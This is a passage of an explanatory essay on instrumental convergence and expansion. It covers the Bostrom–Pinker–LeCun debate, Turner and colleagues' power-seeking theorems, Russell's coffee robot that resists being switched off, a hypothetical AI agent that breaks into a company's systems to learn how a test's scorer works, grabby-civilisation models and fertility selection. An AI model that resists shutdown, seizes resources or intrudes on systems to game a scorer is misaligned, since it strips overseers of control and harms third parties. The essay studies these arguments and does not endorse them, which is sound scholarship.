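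Settling other planets would take a very long time, so the agent would also have to keep the same goal throughout. Bostrom thinks it usually would, because changing the goal makes the current one less likely to be achieved. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take the means to achieve it, presumably because it no longer has that goal.

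### Where the wish to dominate comes from

Pinker thinks highly of human reasoning but denies that it makes anyone want power. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that people who fear power-hungry machines confuse intelligence with motivation. He says humans happen to have both intelligence and a competitive streak because they evolved by natural selection, a competitive process.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that we tend to confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because, for our primate ancestors, intelligence was a means to social dominance and so to having more offspring. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary and, he says, have no wish to dominate anyone. Adult male orangutans do threaten and fight one another, but they fight mainly over females,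 which fits the view that such behaviour comes from reproductive competition rather than intelligence.

Pinker, LeCun and Bostrom largely agree about final goals, since all of them deny that intelligence supplies any. They differ over instrumental goals. An agent can take resources from others without wanting to dominate them, as a builder can destroy an ants' nest without wanting to rule ants. Bostrom's sand-counter might do the same to people. Pinker and LeCun are right that a wish to dominate doesn't come with intelligence, but that doesn't show that an intelligent agent would leave others alone.

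In a public exchange in 2019, Russell argued that a robot with the task of fetching coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that this reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee. His reply holds for a task that the robot can finish, but not for a goal such as winning as many chess games as possible. Whether an agent has reason to keep acquiring resources therefore depends a great deal on whether its goal can be completed.

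### When expansion pays

An agent might have one task, worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It already has a 95 per cent chance of success, so its expected payoff is 95. Expanding would raise the chance to 97 per cent but reduce its payoff by 5, leaving an expected 92, so the agent doesn't expand. Another agent, just as intelligent, has a payoff equal to the resources it holds, which are now worth 100. Expanding would double them, leaving 195 after the same reduction of 5, so this agent expands.

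The table shows variations of the example. Each cell gives the expected payoff from staying, then from expanding. A ruinous conflict leaves the agent with nothing, and expanding uses up resources whether or not there is a conflict.

| Change to the example | Agent with one task | Agent that values resources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 or 92: stays | 100 or 195: expands |
| Expansion costs 1 | 95 or 96: expands | 100 or 199: expands |
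| Expansion costs 110 | 95 or −13: stays | 100 or 90: stays |
| The payoff comes twenty times, for a single cost of 5 | 1,900 or 1,935: expands | 2,000 or 3,995: expands |
| Expansion carries a 5 per cent risk of ruinous conflict | 95 or 87: stays | 100 or 185: expands |
| Expansion carries a 50 per cent risk of ruinous conflict | 95 or 43.5: stays | 100 or 95: stays |

The agent with one task can gain at most 5 from anything, because its chance of success can't rise above 100 per cent. It would never give up more than 5 for all the resources in the universe. But even this agent expands if it has to give up almost nothing to do so. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep recounting them, because each count makes it slightly more certain that there are 32. It would stop only if it had something better to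 do or if recounting had a downside that mattered to it.

Some people argue that the drawbacks of expanding would be small for a very intelligent agent. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know what the drawbacks are without knowing the agent's desires. The objection is partly right, because a more intelligent agent may need less energy to reach an island, but it may still hate leaving home.

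An agent that has to do the same task twenty times has more reason to expand, because it expands once and benefits each time. A long wait for the benefit weakens the case for expanding. Suppose the agent that values resources cares half as much about each year as about the year before, and the extra 100 takes five years to arrive. That 100 is then worth only about 3 today, less than the agent gives up to get it. Bostrom points out that impatience alone needn't end a long expansion, because an impatient agent also cares less about what it will have to give up later. But the delay between giving something up and getting the benefit still matters.

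The two agents differ most clearly over conflict. Even if expansion used no resources, the agent with one task would refuse a risk of ruin above about 2 per cent. The agent that values resources would accept a risk of up to 47.5 per cent, even if expansion used as many resources as originally assumed. It would be more cautious if it valued its second 100 less than its first, as people usually do with a second house. Rivals can also make a limited agent expand. If a neighbour's expansion would cut its chance of success from 95 to 80 per cent, it does better to expand first, for an expected 92.

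### What most goals favour

The example doesn't show which kind of goal is more common. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, approached this question by asking what most possible goals would favour. In their models, an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. The list of rewards represents its goal, and its optimal policy is the way of acting that earns the most. They define the power an agent has in a state s as

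POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent can no longer change it. E is the average over possible goals. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

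Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state for good, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. If it can move freely between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With k such states, its power is k/(k + 1). Ten states give 0.91 and twenty give 0.95, so an agent with ten would gain only about 0.04 on average by doubling its options. More options are better in this model, but the gain is often too small to justify giving up much for them.

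Turner and his co-authors don't need the rewards to be random in this way for their main results. They compare a goal with all the others that assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and the states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so the agent does best by avoiding it in the other eighteen.

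More generally, if one choice leads to options that include a copy of everything another choice offers, at least as many of these rearranged goals favour the first choice as favour the second. Turner and colleagues take this as a reply to the charge that people merely project human instincts onto machines, because the tendency comes from how the options are arranged.

The proofs need strong assumptions. They require that the agent acts optimally, that it knows which state it is in, and that the options in different places match closely enough to count as copies. They also count every rearranged goal equally, though designers don't choose goals at random. Turner and his co-authors acknowledge these limits and describe one environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals.

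Power in their sense also differs from territory or numbers. They conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The theorems are therefore better support for the claim that most goals favour keeping options open than for the claim that most goals favour expansion.

### Useful to have, but worth getting?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people are too quick to infer what an agent will do from what would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that even if agents seek some power, this doesn't show that they would seek enough to disempower humanity. Similarly, Gallow says that being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he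 isn't trying to become one because it would take too much of his time.

Thorstad also questions the counting of options. He imagines replacing the single state of being switched off with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states. An agent that enters can never leave, and it counts sheep slightly differently in each state. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it is the better choice for most goals. Engineers could then make machines safe just by telling them about Dreamland.

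A sensible agent would presumably notice that all these states are much the same, so we can't predict much about what it will choose from how many there are. Similarly, a thousand identical barren islands are hardly better for a settler than one. Real resources often do open up outcomes that differ in important ways, and a defender of the theorems could point this out. But that defense relies on knowing something about what agents want, and the theorems were supposed to work without such knowledge.

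It is also unclear why the rearranged goals matter. Suppose a villager loves his home. If his feelings about every place on Earth were shuffled at random, most shuffles would make him prefer to live somewhere else. That doesn't make him any more likely to leave, because he acts on the feelings he has. Thorstad suggests that the shuffles would matter if designers or training could easily have given an agent one of the other goals. That depends on how people build AI.

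Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and asks what it would choose. He gives every possible outcome, down to the details of how it comes about, its own random value. With only two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, but with more, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. This is because an action with one certain result gets a single random value, which may be very high or very low, while an action with many possible results gets an average, which is usually near the middle. Predictable options are therefore more likely to be the best or the worst available, and the agent chooses the best.

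By this reasoning, an agent with random desires would be slightly less likely to sail to an unknown island. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires and another towards having more choices later. The bias towards more choices might sometimes favour expansion, but he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. One reply is that an agent with a long future, whatever its desires, could gather resources early and decide later how to use them. Gallow answered a version of this argument by saying he wasn't at all confident what random desires would favour in that case.

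Random desires are also a poor model of most goals. Gallow's agent might love one arrangement of pebbles and hate another that is almost identical, whereas someone who wants to feed a family would welcome most kinds of extra food. Real goals may therefore give agents a reason to acquire resources more often than random ones do. But this supports a claim about the goals people and machines tend to have, not about intelligence in general.

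The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for resources to "promote" a goal. On one account, they make achieving the goal more likely, but whether they do depends on the alternative. Buying timber makes you more likely to finish a boat than sitting on the beach does, but less likely than working with the timber you already have. On another account, an action promotes a goal if it fits the goal in some way. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the alarming conclusions people draw from instrumental convergence. His objection is less of a problem for calculations like those in the table, which compare expansion directly with the alternative.

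### Keeping the village and adding an island

The philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He also starts with an agent whose goals are random, and compares the sets of prospects that its choices would open up, where a prospect is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Suppose the people on the coast could keep their village as it is and have the island too. They could still do everything they could do before, and some new things. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller one.

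If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, an agent that cares about anything can do at least slightly better with the larger set, whatever it wants. It will almost certainly choose the larger set, and will accept a risk to get it if the risk is small enough. More money or energy could come close to having this effect. Tarsney's proof doesn't require the agent to want anything like dominance, which supports the reply to Pinker and LeCun.

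But few real choices are like this. Building a boat uses timber that could have gone into houses, and people who sail away can't defend the village. Each choice makes some things possible and others impossible, and Tarsney shows that in many such cases neither option gives the agent more power in a sense that would predict its choice. To predict the choice in those cases, we have to know what the agent wants.

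The prediction becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of almost absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would have every option that anyone else has. The argument is therefore more useful for predicting what Bostrom's machine without rivals would do than for predicting whether people would cross to an island.

There is little evidence yet of what real machines would do in such a position, and even a clear case of intrusion could be hard to interpret. Suppose an AI agent broke into an outside company's systems during a test, solely to learn how the test's scorer worked. It would be intruding on others for a narrow task, without any wish to dominate them. But it might have no reason to keep control of those systems, or to go further, once it understood the scorer.

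## Can expansion win out without anyone wanting it?

Expansion can win out without anyone wanting it, because selection can act on families, cultures and organisations. If some of them spread and pass on whatever made them spread, they end up with most of the territory, whatever their motives. For example, if a villager stays in the home he loves while his neighbours' children settle the next bay, and their children the bay after that, most people on the coast will eventually descend from the neighbours.

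### One per cent of a valley

Suppose a valley has 1,000 people, and ten of them belong to a sect that grows by 2 per cent a year. The other 990 just replace themselves. The sect catches up when

10 × 1.02^t = 990

which gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.02, or about 232 years. After another 232 years the sect has about 98,000 members and makes up 99 per cent of the population. The other 990 people still live there much as before, but they now count for very little.

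The calculation doesn't depend on why the sect grows. Its members might want to fill the valley, think that contraception is a sin, or enjoy having children. Or they might have small families but win many converts. The Shakers, a Christian sect in the United States, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century. They forbade sex, so they relied on converts and adopted children, and only a handful remain.

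Selection favours spreading only if children inherit the tendency to spread, through either genes or upbringing. At 2 per cent a year, the sect produces about 1.64 children per member in each 25-year generation. If fewer than about 61 per cent of those children stay in the sect, its membership falls.

Space can run out too. If the valley can feed only 2,000 people, it fills up about a year after the two groups become equal in size. The sect can then grow only if the others shrink or some people leave. At that point, selection may favour people who can live on less land, or who take land from others, over people who have the most children.

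The other villagers can also enforce a limit. If they expel 3 per cent of the sect each year, its numbers in the valley halve about every 65 years, but if they stop, they double in 35 years. Expulsion may help the sect to spread, because the people expelled have to settle elsewhere.

### Grabby civilisations

Some researchers apply the same reasoning to civilisations on other planets. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and more than ten billion years old. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in about a million years, not counting stops, so even one old civilisation that kept spreading should have reached us by now. The physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly asked in 1950 where everybody was, and people now call the puzzle the Fermi paradox.

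In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily in every direction, visibly changes the regions it controls and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. They think such civilisations are plausible because species, cultures and organisations on Earth have tended to spread into empty territory when they could. They say selection has often favoured behaviour that helped them spread, and that individual motives are "mostly irrelevant" to this selection.

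Hanson and his co-authors allow that any one civilisation might have only a tiny chance of expanding. But if 9,999 civilisations stay around one star each and another takes 100,000 galaxies, that one holds practically all the territory.

Their model has three parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | How steeply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time | How long stages in the history of life on Earth lasted | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
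| k | The timescale on which grabby civilisations appear | The present age of the universe, treated as a typical starting date for one | Rate of appearance known to within about a factor of two |
| s | The speed at which they expand | We don't see any | More than half the speed of light |

The chance that a given region has produced a grabby civilisation by time t is (t/k)^n, where k is a constant, unless another one has already taken the region. This formula comes from the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 suggestion that evolution has to get through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one such step is roughly proportional to the time available, so the chance of completing n of them is roughly proportional to the nth power of that time. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.

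The estimate of how fast grabby civilisations expand is based on the fact that we see none. If they expanded slowly, their light would reach us long before they did, and many would look larger than the full Moon. If they expand almost as fast as light, we have little time to see them before they arrive. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) gives the chance that at least one is visible from Earth as 1 − v³/c³, where v is their speed and c is the speed of light. That is 88 per cent at half the speed of light and 27 per cent at nine-tenths. The formula relies on a disputed rule of probability that favours theories on which observers like us were more likely to exist.

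Hanson and colleagues infer from these estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each would eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants might meet one between 200 million and two billion years from now.

The model assumes, rather than shows, that expanders win. In it, grabby civilisations never stop or collapse, and civilisations that stay at home cannot resist them. The model calculates when and where grabby civilisations would appear if they exist.

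The main evidence that grabby civilisations exist is that humans seem to have appeared early. Most stars will last much longer than the Sun. If planets around the longest-lived stars can stay habitable for over a trillion years, and evolution has several hard steps, fewer than 1 per cent of advanced civilisations should appear as early as ours. Grabby civilisations would explain our early appearance, because others could evolve on a planet only before it was taken. This explanation is reasonable, but small, long-lived stars may also be unsuitable for life. Hanson and his co-authors reply that nearly all of these stars would have to be unsuitable to remove the puzzle. We may also be early by chance, since some civilisation has to be early.

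We can also use the model to estimate how rare expansion would have to be for us to have neighbours. For us to expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy, more than 10,000 civilisations would have to die out or never expand for every one that becomes grabby. For us to expect one there now, the ratio would have to be more than ten million to one, assuming that non-grabby civilisations last a million years.

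### One launch is enough

Olson points out that a civilisation stays at home only if everyone in it agrees to, while expansion takes a single decision to launch one fast spacecraft that can copy itself. Suppose 1,000 groups could launch one, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given century. The chance that none does is about 37 per cent over one century and about 1 in 22,000 over ten.

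This calculation assumes that the groups decide independently, which a government could prevent by controlling every launch site. A civilisation spread across a galaxy would be harder to control. Olson (2018) argues in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* that even a mild preference for expansion at any one of its hundred billion solar systems would be enough to send the civilisation to other galaxies. Olson (2015) accepts in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* that most civilisations might decline to expand, but argues that the few that do expand would control nearly all the resources in the universe.

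Most of Olson's expanders want to expand, though usually as a means to another goal. He imagines them gathering matter and energy for some enormous project rather than moving because their planet is crowded. This suggests that expansion could win out when hardly anyone wants it, but doesn't support the stronger claim that it could when nobody does. He also describes an accident in which people build an AI with a simple goal and too few safeguards, and it has no reason to stop at the edge of the solar system. Expansion might then happen without any of the builders wanting it, although the AI would still pursue it as a means to its goal.

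### Cities instead of empires

The astronomer Milan Ćirković expects advanced civilisations to use what they have more efficiently instead of acquiring more. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star, with a "city-state", which stays mostly in its own planetary system. A compact civilisation can coordinate better, because messages don't take years to arrive. It needn't run out of energy soon, because stars turn less than 1 per cent of their mass into usable energy by fusion, and the gravity of a burnt-out star could supply at least ten times as much. An empire would also have to spend resources on wars, and its armies might turn on its own citizens.

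Ćirković argues mainly that the urge to fill new territory comes from natural selection. If a civilisation comes to consist of robots or digital minds, he thinks it will have little reason to keep that urge. But selection can act on anything that copies itself. If some digital minds copy themselves more often than others, and their copies do the same, those minds will become the most numerous even if none has inherited a biological wish for children. Ćirković allows that other kinds of evolution could replace natural selection, but that would require the civilisation to control copying.

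Even if most civilisations became city-states, a few empires could still take everything else. Ćirković's best answer, which he takes from Parkinson, is that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. Not every civilisation would then have to choose restraint. But the city-states would have to notice the expansion early and be able to reach it, which probably requires some presence across much of the galaxy.

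Ćirković also argues that city-states have been far more common in human history than empires, of which he counts no more than two dozen. That is a fair point about numbers, but the selection argument is about territory, and the Greek cities he admires ended up under Macedonia and then Rome. Those empires later broke up, though, so an expander doesn't necessarily keep the territory it takes.

He thinks the absence of visible empires in nearby galaxies supports his view. One search of about 100,000 galaxies found no sign of the waste heat that a galaxy-wide civilisation should give off. But in nearly all of Olson's scenarios, we would have to look at least 250 million light years away before we could expect to see one, so finding none nearby is consistent with both views.

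### Growth that has to end

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) argues that civilisations can't keep growing exponentially, so fast growers must either slow down or collapse. Exponential growth clearly has to end. Suppose a civilisation uses all the resources around one star and its needs grow by 2 per cent a year. After 1,000 years it needs about 400 million stars. Even at the speed of light, it could have reached only the roughly ten million stars within 1,000 light years.

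Expansion can continue after exponential growth ends, though. In Fisher's equation, the population stops growing in places that are full while its front keeps moving at a steady speed. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses a similar civilisation that limits growth wherever resources run short but allows it at the frontier. If such a civilisation is possible, the Fermi paradox remains.

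Haqq-Misra and Baum reply that a civilisation might grow too slowly to have reached us. They point out that the !Kung San of the Kalahari are intelligent but their population doesn't grow exponentially, and that the growth of the world's population is slowing. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024), which takes up their argument, stresses that the usual assumption of endless growth comes from observing only one planet. But a civilisation that began billions of years ago would have to spread extremely slowly not to have reached us by now. Even if it took ten billion years to cross the galaxy, it would average about three kilometres a second, including stops. The Voyager 1 spacecraft, launched in 1977, is travelling at about 17 kilometres a second.

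Collapse is a better answer to the objection about exceptions. If expanders all ran out of resources in the same way, nearly all of them could fail without any agreement. Still, colonies around different stars would have separate supplies, so the failure of one needn't cause the others to fail. The evidence from Earth is also disputed. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite Easter Island as a society that declined because it used up its resources, but a 2024 study of ancient DNA found no sign of a population collapse there before Europeans arrived.

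### Colonies that stop

Expansion might also stall in some places and continue in others. *The Fermi Paradox* (Landis, 1998) assumes that ships have a maximum range and that each colony soon develops its own culture because messages from home take so long. Each colony has a probability P of founding more colonies, and otherwise founds none.

The result depends on how P compares with a critical value. Below it, expansion ends after a limited number of colonies. Well above it, colonies fill most of the galaxy, leaving small gaps surrounded by colonies that have stopped expanding. Near the critical value, both the settled regions and the gaps can be very large, and the Earth might be in a gap.

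Mathematicians call this kind of problem percolation, after water seeping through porous rock. If the stars form a cubic grid and ships can reach only the six nearest stars, the critical value is about 0.31. If ships can also travel diagonally, they can reach 26 stars, and the critical value falls to about 0.10. A civilisation with better ships is therefore much less likely to stall.

The objection about exceptions is less of a problem for Landis, because many of his civilisations do expand. He only needs the colonies around us to have stopped expanding and to stay that way. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014) describes the objection that such colonies could start expanding later, or die out and leave room for their neighbours. If a colony has a 1 per cent chance of starting to expand in each thousand years, the chance that it still hasn't after a million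 years is about 1 in 23,000.

According to Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012), Hair and Hedman built a similar model with 26 neighbours for each star and concluded that the Earth is very unlikely to be in a gap large enough to have gone undiscovered. In their model, competition for new worlds and the filling of gaps can slow outward expansion. Still, *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* leaves open whether gaps can explain the paradox.

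Landis gives every colony the same P, whatever its parent colony was like, which assumes that the tendency to spread isn't inherited. But settlers' descendants might keep their ships, skills and perhaps some of their restlessness. P would then rise along the frontier, and might pass the critical value even if it began below it. Landis can reply that a colony has thousands of years to change between voyages. The pause in Polynesia shows that the descendants of great navigators can go many generations without settling a new island.

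### Small probes and backups

In the preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, which has not been peer reviewed, Ivliev (2026) suggests that expansion could be hard to see. Ivliev argues that once a civilisation has automated factories in space, it could send small probes to other stars as backups of its knowledge and biology. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, a ten-kilogram probe would have 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about as much as a large nuclear power station produces in half a day. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years.

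Ivliev thinks it implausible that every advanced civilisation would refuse to do this, since civilisations have different values and a single exception could seed a large region. He therefore concludes that probably no old, stable civilisation with this technology arose close enough to reach us. His energy figure leaves out braking on arrival, but the energy needed could be much higher and still be small for such a civilisation.

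Ivliev's argument about exceptions also counts against his own prediction. He expects expansion to be quiet because a sensible civilisation would limit how often its probes copy themselves. But if one line of probes lost its limit and passed on the change, it would soon outnumber the others. Quiet expansion therefore needs nearly universal restraint too. He also accepts that quiet expansion would be hard to distinguish from no expansion at all.

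### What people can do about it

Selection can favour bacteria that spread, so the process doesn't need intelligence. Intelligence lets a population reach more places, including some it could never reach by drifting. It also lets people see where the process is heading and agree to stop it.

Such agreements can last a long time. In 1635, Japan's Tokugawa rulers forbade their subjects to travel abroad, on pain of death, and kept the ban for more than two centuries. It worked because one government controlled the ports. But one society's ban doesn't restrain others, and in 1853 American warships arrived to demand that Japan open its harbours.

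In 1959, twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which suspended disputes over territorial claims in Antarctica. The treaty is a better example of restraint among rivals, since no single government could impose it. But it is also a fairly easy case, because hardly anyone wants to live there and the countries can inspect one another's bases. Restraint would be harder if the territory were more valuable, or if a small group could secretly occupy it.

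### Will large families take over?

Falling birth rates show that people's wants can limit reproduction, at least for now. Selection gave people a sex drive and made them care about their children, which was enough to produce descendants before reliable contraception. People can have both traits without wanting as many descendants as possible. But people still differ in how many children they have, and children from large families tend to have slightly larger families, so some researchers expect selection to push birth rates back up.

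Suppose women have 1.6 children on average, with a variance of 1.6. Large families contribute more children to the next generation, so the average child has a mother with 1.6 + 1.6/1.6 = 2.6 children, one more than the average woman. If children inherit 15 per cent of that difference, through genes or upbringing, women in the next generation will have 1.75 children on average. At that rate, births would return to the replacement level of about 2.1 in three or four generations, if nothing else changed.

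In 2019, Jason Collins and Lionel Page used this kind of reasoning to revise the United Nations' population projections. They treated family size as partly heritable and found that the world's population would probably grow larger than the UN expected. The growth of some small groups with high birth rates provides some support for this. The Amish, a traditional Christian community, have grown from about 5,000 people in North America in 1900 to more than 400,000 today, and most Amish children join the church as adults. If their numbers kept doubling every twenty years, there would be eight billion Amish in less than three centuries.

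But other changes can easily overwhelm an increase of 0.15 children per generation. South Korean women had about six children each in 1960 and about 0.75 in 2024. A culture of large families can also disappear quickly. The Catholic Church had long encouraged large families in Quebec, but women there went from having about four children each in the late 1950s to fewer than 1.5 by the mid-1980s. Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled the inheritance of family size in 2014 and found that it tends to raise birth rates over time, but that low birth rates could last if new ways of life keep spreading. Each generation would then find new reasons to have fewer children before selection had undone the effect of the old ones.

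Selection therefore probably pushes birth rates upwards, but nobody knows whether it will be strong enough to reverse their fall. Projecting Amish growth over centuries is especially risky, because the Amish grow within a much larger society that buys their furniture, runs the hospitals they use and defends the country. They are pacifists, so if they became the majority, they would have to change their beliefs or find another way to defend the country.
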